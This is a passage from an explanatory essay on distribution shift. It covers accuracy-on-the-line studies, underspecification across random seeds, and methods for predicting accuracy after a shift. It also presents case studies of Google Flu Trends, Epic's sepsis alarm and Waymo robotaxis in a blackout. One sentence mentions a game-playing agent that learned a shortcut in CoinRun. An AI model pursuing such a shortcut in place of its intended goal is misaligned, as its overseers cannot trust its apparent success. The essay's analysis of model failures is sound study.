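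*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to do this without labels, by counting how often two models give the same answer. The method works only where accuracy before and after a shift falls on a line. In those cases the agreement rate falls on nearly the same line, so analysts can fit u and v to the agreement rates and then use the same values for the accuracy line.

### Why the points fall on a line

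Older theory gave little reason to expect such regularity. It usually guarantees only that a model's accuracy before and after a shift differs by no more than some measure of the distance between the two distributions, which allows any pattern within that limit.

Recht and colleagues suggested a simple model that produces a line, while stressing that it may not be the true explanation. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and suppose that the classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy over the whole test set is

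accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit function removes the outer Φ and leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with s. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but each classifier keeps the same s. The transformed accuracies on both sets are therefore linear in s, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line. If the second set's pictures are harder on average, its μ is larger and the line is lower.

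This argument holds only if one number captures everything that matters about a classifier and the same pictures are hard for all classifiers. It does not apply if pictures that are hard for one classifier are easy for another with the same accuracy.

Miller and colleagues proposed a different model, in which a line appears when the shift is unrelated to anything the classifiers have learned and doesn't change how the pictures' features vary together. They tested the second condition by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. Noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel gave an R² of only 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures gave 0.93.

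### Shifts that break or reverse the line

The clearest exception in the same study is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. Models classify each image by whether it contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

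Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation between accuracy on old and new data can reverse on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each with ten new random starts and one to ten passes through the training data, producing 1,000 models. Within nearly every network, the models with slightly higher accuracy at the old hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The team then trained another 24,000 models with a method that pushes them to use different features of the image. These showed the full pattern, in which accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the old ones up to a point and then fell.

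Earlier studies could easily have missed these downward trends, which disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks in one plot. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets, this time with standard training methods. One was Waterbirds, in which the background of a bird photograph is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. The common practice of stopping training when held-out accuracy is highest led to lower accuracy after the shift than stopping at another point would have.

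Reversals arise when a feature helps in training and misleads afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that sees cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and takes any animal on grass for a cow. Suppose that the animal's shape gives the right answer for 80% of pictures, both before and after a shift. The background gives the right answer for 95% of pictures in training but only 20% afterwards. If a model goes by the background for a share b of pictures and by the shape for the rest, then

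accuracy before = 80% + 15% × b

accuracy after = 80% − 60% × b

Training favours a larger b because a larger b raises accuracy on the training pictures and on any held-out test from the same source. For each point of accuracy gained before the shift, a model loses four after it. Plotting accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it for many such models, each with its own b, would give a line sloping down.

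If the background still gives the right answer for 90% of pictures after the shift, accuracy after the shift becomes 80% + 10% × b, and the line slopes up, even though the models depend on the background as much as before. The direction of the slope depends on whether the background remains more reliable than the shape. Models that have learned the wrong thing can therefore produce a rising line, as long as the test didn't include conditions in which the wrong thing fails.

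D'Amour and colleagues cite a similar medical case. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors draw around lesions they already consider cancerous. The ink helps predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model on such pictures has to use it. But the ink would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient. Game-playing agents can learn similar shortcuts, as one did in the video game CoinRun.

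Errors in the labels can also reverse the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the error after a shift for a simple linear classifier whose training data contain both wrong labels and nuisance features, which have no bearing on the answer. A model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by giving weight to irrelevant features. This may do little harm until a shift changes the usual values of those features, but it may then greatly increase the model's error.

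Two papers question how much the straight lines prove. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular test sets with a clear line lack the harmful shifts in misleading features that they are supposed to test for. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that such test sets contain coherent groups of pictures for which the line does not hold. For example, if most of the new photographs still show cows on grass, an upward trend in accuracy on those can hide a downward trend on the photographs of cows at the beach.

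A high R² can even come from models that have learned nothing. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They first used a language model to turn each person's record into a list of numbers. Many of these models gave the same answer for everyone. The accuracy of such a model is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all of these models are at the same point in the plot. A cluster like that can make the line seem to fit much better than it does.

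Held-out accuracy is still an excellent guide to which model will do better on new photographs collected in much the same way as the old ones. But it is a poor guide when the shift affects a feature the models learned to depend on, and the accuracy record doesn't show which features those are.

### Identical training, different failures

The models in these plots mostly differ in design or training. D'Amour and colleagues asked what happens when they differ in nothing but chance. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on a held-out test. Their simplest example comes from epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

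β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks determine only this difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the growth rate is 20% a day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 20%. Both versions fit the early data equally well. In the standard equations, however, the first leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of under 5%. More case counts from the same early weeks wouldn't help to choose between them.

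Neural networks have millions of such adjustable numbers. Training starts from random values, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. The seed can affect which of the equally good solutions training reaches. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed, and 30 copies of BiT that differed only in the random start of their final training on ImageNet. They then ran all the copies on stress tests, which deliberately change the test conditions. Some of these tests used ImageNet pictures that a program had heavily corrupted. The table gives the average accuracy and, in parentheses, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

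| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. BiT's much broader training raised every score but did not remove the variation, and on pictures with altered contrast its copies varied more than ResNet-50's did.

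Models with similar average accuracy can also behave differently. All the copies of ResNet-50 scored close to 26% on ObjectNet, but any two of them gave different answers for an average of 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

The team repeated the experiment with a system for finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of the final training stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The team measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. AUC varied more across the ten copies on the 287 photographs from the new camera than on the 3,712 in the standard test, and the smaller sample alone is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on all four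 familiar cameras, meaning that their predicted disease probabilities matched the actual frequencies about equally well. Their calibration differed markedly on the fifth camera, so a clinic could not have used the results from the first four to decide which copy to install.

A longer held-out test can't solve this problem. Two models' error rates on a distribution can't differ by more than the share of cases on which their answers differ. If they disagree only about photographs from a fifth camera, and the test distribution contains none, their error rates on it are equal and no test drawn from it can distinguish them, however long. If they also disagree on familiar cases, as the copies of ResNet-50 do, a long enough test may show that one is better by a few hundredths of a point. But among these copies, D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy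 on the corrupted pictures, all statistically compatible with zero. Accuracy on ObjectNet was a partial exception, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for BiT. To choose between such models, a developer needs information from outside the training distribution, such as a stress test or knowledge of which features should matter.

This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their ImageNet models covered a wide range of accuracies, and across such a range, better models usually do better after a shift too. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 have practically the same held-out accuracy, so the line can't be used to distinguish them. An operator can therefore use held-out accuracy to choose a 2018 network over a 2012 one, but not to predict which copy of the 2018 network will stay accurate with a new camera.

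### Attempts to predict accuracy after a shift

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy under new conditions from unlabelled cases, so developers don't have to label them. One such method, average thresholded confidence, starts with the model's known accuracy on old cases. If that accuracy is 90%, the analyst finds a confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those cases. The share of new cases above that level is the predicted accuracy. No method of this kind can work for every shift, because unlabelled cases don't determine accuracy without assumptions about the shift.

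Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods, including this one and the agreement method, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted test sets. Most of the methods did well on pictures that a program had corrupted, for example by adding noise or blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people. Yu and colleagues note that earlier studies had mostly used corrupted pictures, which made the methods look better than they were. One possible reason for the failures is that classifiers rely on misleading features. A classifier that relies on the background may be just as confident about a camel on grass as about a cow, so its confidence gives no warning. *ODD* (2025), which refines an earlier method called Dis², aims for a cautious lower limit on accuracy instead of a best estimate, and its evaluation includes how often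 the true accuracy stays above that limit.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use no data from the new conditions at all. Their idea is that a robust model should respond similarly to two pictures of the same thing. They take 2,000 matched pairs of old pictures, such as two photographs from one ImageNet category or two chest X-rays of one patient, and 2,000 random pairs. For each pair they compute the squared difference between the model's outputs. Then

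STAMP = 1 − (average difference for matched pairs) / (average difference for random pairs)

A score near 1 means the outputs depend mainly on what the picture shows. If the score is near 0, the outputs vary as much between two pictures of the same thing as between pictures of different things. Computing the score takes about 12 seconds per model.

Ranking 27 ImageNet models by STAMP gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was at least 0.905 on four other shifts. STAMP also added predictive information beyond ImageNet accuracy. For 44 chest X-ray models, the rank correlation between STAMP and performance was between 0.844 and 0.855 on three outside collections. On a fourth, which covers only pneumonia, it was 0.311, and it rose to 0.663 when Mahbub and Biswas recomputed the score for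 pneumonia alone.

These are strong results for a method that needs no new data, but a second analysis of the X-ray models was less favourable to STAMP. On the probit scale, the models' ordinary performance on the old X-rays predicted their performance on the same three collections at least as well as STAMP did. The correlations were 0.79 to 0.83 for ordinary performance and 0.71 to 0.76 for STAMP, a difference that was not statistically significant. STAMP did help to explain which models fell above or below the line.

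The method ranks models but doesn't estimate how accurate each will be. Its supporting theory assumes a covariate shift of limited size, and Mahbub and Biswas list concept shift among the cases where the method is expected to fail. If a hospital changes its definition of pneumonia, the correct labels for its old X-rays may change, but the X-rays and the score stay the same.

Any score that uses only old data is also limited because it gives each model a single number, and so ranks the models in the same order for every possible shift. That ranking can't be right for both pixelation and motion blur if different models do best on each. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on one kind of corruption was only weakly related to accuracy on another.

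## Health predictions in use: Google Flu Trends and the Epic sepsis alarm

Researchers can retest an image classifier on new photographs without affecting anyone. Checking a system that people already rely on is harder, partly because the correct answers may arrive late or not at all. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States, and official figures showed within about two weeks how accurate each estimate was. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but hospitals often can't tell even afterwards whether a warning was right.

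### How Google chose 45 searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from a network of doctors on the share of visits for influenza-like illness. The results take one or two weeks to appear. Many people search the web when they fall ill, so Google tried to estimate the same share from searches, with a delay of about a day. It launched Flu Trends in November 2008.

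Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and counted how often people had entered each one in every week since 2003. For each query they fitted the formula

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + error

where P is the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, Q is the query's share of all searches, logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and β0 and β1 are the numbers that the fitting adjusts. The team did this separately for nine regions of the country, which made 450 million models, and ranked the queries by how well each one alone reproduced the CDC's figures in held-out weeks.

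They then combined the best queries by adding up their shares, and found that the top 45 gave the best fit. All 45 concerned flu, related illnesses or remedies, although the program had no information about what any query meant. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, whose season coincides with the flu season. Adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", made the fit much worse.

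The final model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the weeks used for fitting. In 42 later weeks, which the team had kept out of every earlier step, the correlation was 0.97. This was careful work by the usual standards of held-out testing, but the 1,152 regional figures used to fit the model came from only four flu seasons, and the 42 test weeks added little more than one season. The CDC supplied no figures for the months outside the flu season, so the team couldn't test how the model would do in summer.

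Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might also search for flu, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert. The formula does not adjust for such searches. If β1 is close to 1, doubling the number of searches roughly doubles the estimate, whether or not the people searching are sick.

### The 2009 pandemic and the revised model

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of H1N1 flu spread from Mexico to the United States. Google's national estimates stayed below the normal level from May to August. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that official figures showed 30 to 40 times as much extra illness as Google's estimates. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state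 peaked at 1.4%.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a later study by a team from Google and the CDC, found that queries about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, had made up almost half of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than they previously had for the same amount of flu, though searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the epidemic closely. This was largely a concept shift, since the same level of searching now corresponded to more illness. Cook and colleagues suggest that the new virus may have caused different complications, and that people may use different words when they have flu in summer.

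Google launched a revised model in September 2009, fitted partly to data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and 72% of them contained the word "flu", up from 14%. The revised model did well in the autumn wave, when its national estimate peaked at 7.1% and the CDC's figure at 7.7%.

Google also replaced its published estimates for earlier years with estimates from the revised model. The published history therefore followed the spring wave closely at the national level, even though the live system had missed it. Olson and colleagues separated the live estimates from the retrospective ones and compared each model with official figures, first over the period used to fit it and then over the period that followed. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the official figures that the estimates account for.

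| Model and area | Fitting period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Original, United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Original, Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Original, New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Revised, United States | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Revised, Mid-Atlantic states | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Revised, New York City | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Only the revised model in New York City did better later, and it had fitted poorly there to begin with.

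### Two years of overestimates

The revised model then erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. The worst errors came in the winter of 2012–13, when Google's national estimate peaked at 10.6% and the CDC's figure at 6.1%. Over the whole season, Google's estimates implied 2.7 times as much extra illness as the CDC recorded. They also put the peak three weeks late, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes.

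One possible cause is the way Google chose the queries. If only one irrelevant query in a million matched the CDC's figures by luck, 50 million candidates would include 50 such queries, more than the original model used. Requiring a match in all nine regions makes lucky matches less likely, but it doesn't exclude queries that follow the calendar, because all nine regions have winter at the same time. Testing the model on held-out weeks from other winters doesn't exclude them either. A model that partly detects winter will do well in ordinary seasons and miss an outbreak that starts in April, which fits what happened in 2009. This cause doesn't explain why the estimates were too high for two years.

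Changes in public behaviour better explain part of that period. The 2012–13 season started early, was moderately severe and received heavy news coverage, so many healthy people may have searched for flu, as Ginsberg and colleagues had feared. But the estimates were also more than 50% too high the previous winter, which was mild. The revised model's estimates did not jump in the same way during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the swine flu scare of 2009, but this is weak evidence that the model could stay accurate during a panic, because Google had fitted it using data from both periods.

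Google was also changing its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who searched for general information about flu might now click on a suggested search for treatments, adding to the count of flu-related searches even though no more people were ill. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. In *Mistaken Analysis* (2014), the social scientist David Lazer criticises Google for assuming a constant relationship between searches and flu while its search technology changed.

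This explanation fits the timing best, since the long run of overestimates began about two months after the first of these announcements. The evidence is still circumstantial, because Google never published its list of queries and outsiders couldn't check which ones had risen, or when.

### Why the error lasted

Anyone could compare Google's estimates with the CDC's figures a week or two later. The estimates were too high in all but eight of 108 weeks, so at least one run of overestimates must have lasted 12 weeks or more. Yet the 2009 model was still running in 2013, largely unchanged, although Cook and colleagues had written that Google would update it every year. Google recalibrated it for the 2013–14 season.

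Measuring accuracy by correlation probably helped to hide the problem. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not whether they are at the same level, so estimates that are exactly double the truth every week have a perfect correlation of 1. R² was still 0.90 in 2012–13, when Google's estimates were far too high, and 0.78 in New York City in spring 2009, when the estimates hardly rose. *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, repeats the claim that Flu Trends was at first "97% accurate", which appears to treat the launch correlation of 0.97 as a share of correct answers.

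Cook and colleagues also found that the original model's typical error had tripled during the pandemic. They still concluded that both models had "performed well", partly because the original model's correlation over the whole 2009 pandemic was 0.91. For the first wave alone, it was 0.29. The second wave was much larger and dominated the overall figure, which hid the weak correlation in the first.

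Comparing Flu Trends with a simple alternative would have been more revealing. By 2013, projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates of current flu levels than Flu Trends did. Over one test period, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.31 for the projection. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.23, so the search data did contain useful information.

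The combination worked because the errors persisted from week to week. If the last few estimates have all been double the official figure, halving the next one is a sensible correction. Google could have done this without delaying its estimates. The correction would have helped much less in April 2009, because the first official figures to show the error would have arrived one or two weeks after the outbreak began, and those were the weeks when Flu Trends was meant to be useful. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

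### What the sepsis alarm predicts

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists the failure of Flu Trends in 2009 alongside problems with hospital software. Its main example is the sepsis model made by Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software.

Early antibiotics and fluids save lives in sepsis, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Epic's model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The first version used logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record and converts the total into a risk. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

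The best-known outside test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), in which a team at Michigan examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC, the chance that it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and random scores would give 0.5. At the threshold of six, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, but still raised alerts for 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only about 12% of these alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

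The model also helped little with cases that doctors had been slow to treat. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a different question. The gap therefore does not measure distribution shift alone. Differences between hospitals also affect the model's performance, and University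 of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

The timing of the scores mattered a great deal. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital and tested the model three times, each time using only the scores it had produced up to a certain moment.

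| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition. The model had access to antibiotic orders in the record, so part of its apparent skill came from what doctors already suspected, a problem researchers call label leakage. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the record contains less information about the patient early in a stay. But an alarm is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, and at that stage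 this one did no better than chance.

### Michigan switches the alarm off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off Epic's sepsis alerts. Nurses had complained that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to false alerts caused by a change in the hospital's patients. The pandemic had weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever was now often a sign of the new virus.

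The number of alerts rose at other hospitals as well. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, partly because the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 as hospitals cancelled planned operations and less sick people stayed away. That fall alone would have raised the share to about 14% if alerts had stayed at 953 a day, but alerts also increased by 43%, to 1,363 a day.

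These figures don't show that the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct, and many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. The claim that the alerts were spurious is based on the judgement of the hospital's clinicians. Even correct alerts could have been a burden, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

The hospital could act quickly because the number of alerts is visible without any labels, and nurses could see within weeks that something had changed. The study showing how poorly the model had performed under ordinary conditions in 2018 and 2019 did not appear until 2021. Michigan later went back to using the model for alerts.

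Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals appoint a committee to oversee such systems and make it easy for clinicians to report problems. A hospital can foresee many of the causes of shift on their checklist, such as a new scanner, a software update or a new set of diagnostic codes. When the cause is a new disease, the hospital depends on staff noticing the problem and on somebody having the authority to switch the model off.

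### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four US health systems. The updated model performed better than the original, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Its results agree reasonably well with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

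The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also differed between sites. It was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, even though all four had already adjusted the model to their own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or receive far too many alerts. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against using the scores.

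The new version's measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system in Massachusetts, where the model was not adjusted to local patients. The usual method counts each stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

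Staff don't know in advance which eight hours will matter. When the team checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Unlike the first analysis, this one counted early false alerts against the model even if the patient developed sepsis days later. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first. Simulating an eight-hour silence lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because false alerts early in a stay suppressed correct ones later.

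### Labels that the alerts themselves change

Google received an official flu figure every week that its own estimates barely influenced. Hospitals have no equivalent for sepsis. Doctors often can't tell whether a patient had it until afterwards, and having physicians carefully review each record would take too long for hundreds of thousands of stays. Researchers therefore identify cases automatically, using definitions based on what the record contains.

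Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if signs of organ failure appeared or worsened close to the time that a clinician suspected an infection. They took an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics as evidence of that suspicion. Because an alert is meant to prompt clinicians to order cultures and give antibiotics, it can help cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert count as correct.

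Suppose that 100 patients trigger an alert, and that 12 of them would develop sepsis if nobody reacted. If early treatment prevents organ failure in six of the 12, the record will show only six correct alerts, and the model will look less accurate because its alerts worked. Now suppose that treatment prevents nothing, but the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten of the other patients, whose organs are failing for a different reason. Those ten now also meet the definition of sepsis, so the record will show 22 correct alerts. The model's predictions were equally good in both cases, but its measured success rate was 6% in the first and 22% in the second.

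The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated. If the model missed them too, the share of cases it missed will look lower than it was.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated their accuracy figures, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. The share of patients labelled with sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old one. The second reason offers only limited reassurance, because the old version's alerts may have influenced the labels for years. The hospitals adjusted the new version to their own historical records, which probably include some of those labels.

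The cleanest remedy is to run the model silently, calculating scores that nobody sees. Tufts was doing this when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data, so the model could not have influenced their labels. But a silent run covers only the period before the hospital turns the alerts on. Once staff rely on the alerts, switching them off to obtain uninfluenced labels may harm patients, and the four health systems in the larger study did not consider it feasible. While the alerts stay on, a shift in the patients is hard to distinguish from a change in how doctors respond to the alerts.

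Outside checks have also been slow. When Wong, Currey and colleagues published the first large test of the new version across several health systems, it had been available for more than three years and hundreds of hospitals were using it.

### What regulators ask for after approval

The sepsis model did not need review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices, including many AI programs, may go on the market. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* adds that no formal system monitored the model's performance across hospitals, and nobody had to report to a central body when a patient received poor care because of it.

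For the devices it does review, the FDA recommended in January 2025 draft guidance that developers have a plan for monitoring performance in use. On September 30, 2025, it asked the public for "current, practical approaches" to measuring that performance, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs (quoted in Newberger (2025), *Request for Comments*). According to Healthcare Dive, the agency reasoned that existing procedures can establish how well a device performs at the start but were not designed to predict its behaviour as patients, equipment and medical practice change. The FDA preferred methods that hospitals already used on a large scale, and it did not propose any new requirements.

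In August 2026 the FDA (2026) followed with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and again asked about monitoring after approval. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Both criteria concern the harm an error could do and leave out how likely the device's conditions are to change. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October the FDA listed AI among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

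The most concrete step so far is an FDA contract to build a system for tracking AI devices after they enter use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, notes that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices and has had no central way to track their performance. Such a system will need labels from hospitals to measure accuracy and not just changes in the number of alerts. For an alarm like Epic's, those labels would still depend partly on how staff responded to the alarm.

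## Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout and on closed freeway lanes

Bystanders can see when a driverless taxi stops in the middle of a junction, whereas hospitals often can't tell whether a sepsis alert was right. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left some stuck in traffic, and during 2026 others repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Over the same period, Waymo reported far fewer crashes than human drivers have.

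### What the crash record covers

By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. That month the company also said they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. By September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A hundred million miles is enough to compare injuries but well short of the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

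These are Waymo's own figures, and they count only crashes. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour, or drives through roadworks without hitting anyone, adds miles but no crash to the record, so it slightly improves the crash rate. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo gave the pedestrian figure while announcing a recall prompted by its cars' repeated failure to stop for school buses.

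The figures are also averages over the roads and conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo had tested on California freeways for years but began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The miles driven by December 2025 therefore include only a few weeks of that service.

### Thousands of dark traffic lights

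On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on major streets, and police directed traffic. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes Waymo cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and resumed service a day later.

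Waymo's software already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the software sometimes sends a request for Waymo's remote staff to confirm its choice before the car moves. During the blackout, many cars sent these requests at about the same time. The backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was young, and it says they had worked well in smaller outages.

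Waymo did not say how many requests the cars sent, how many people were there to answer them, or how long the delays lasted. It also did not say how many cars got stuck, so the 7,000 crossings do not give a success rate.

Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated about several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The outage might have cut the wireless link between cars and staff, or the cars might have rejected the staff's advice. The staff might also have received more requests than they could handle, and poor sorting of those requests could have made the delays worse. Waymo's account supports the idea that staff were overloaded, but it doesn't show how well the company managed the queue.

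### How familiar cases overload the staff
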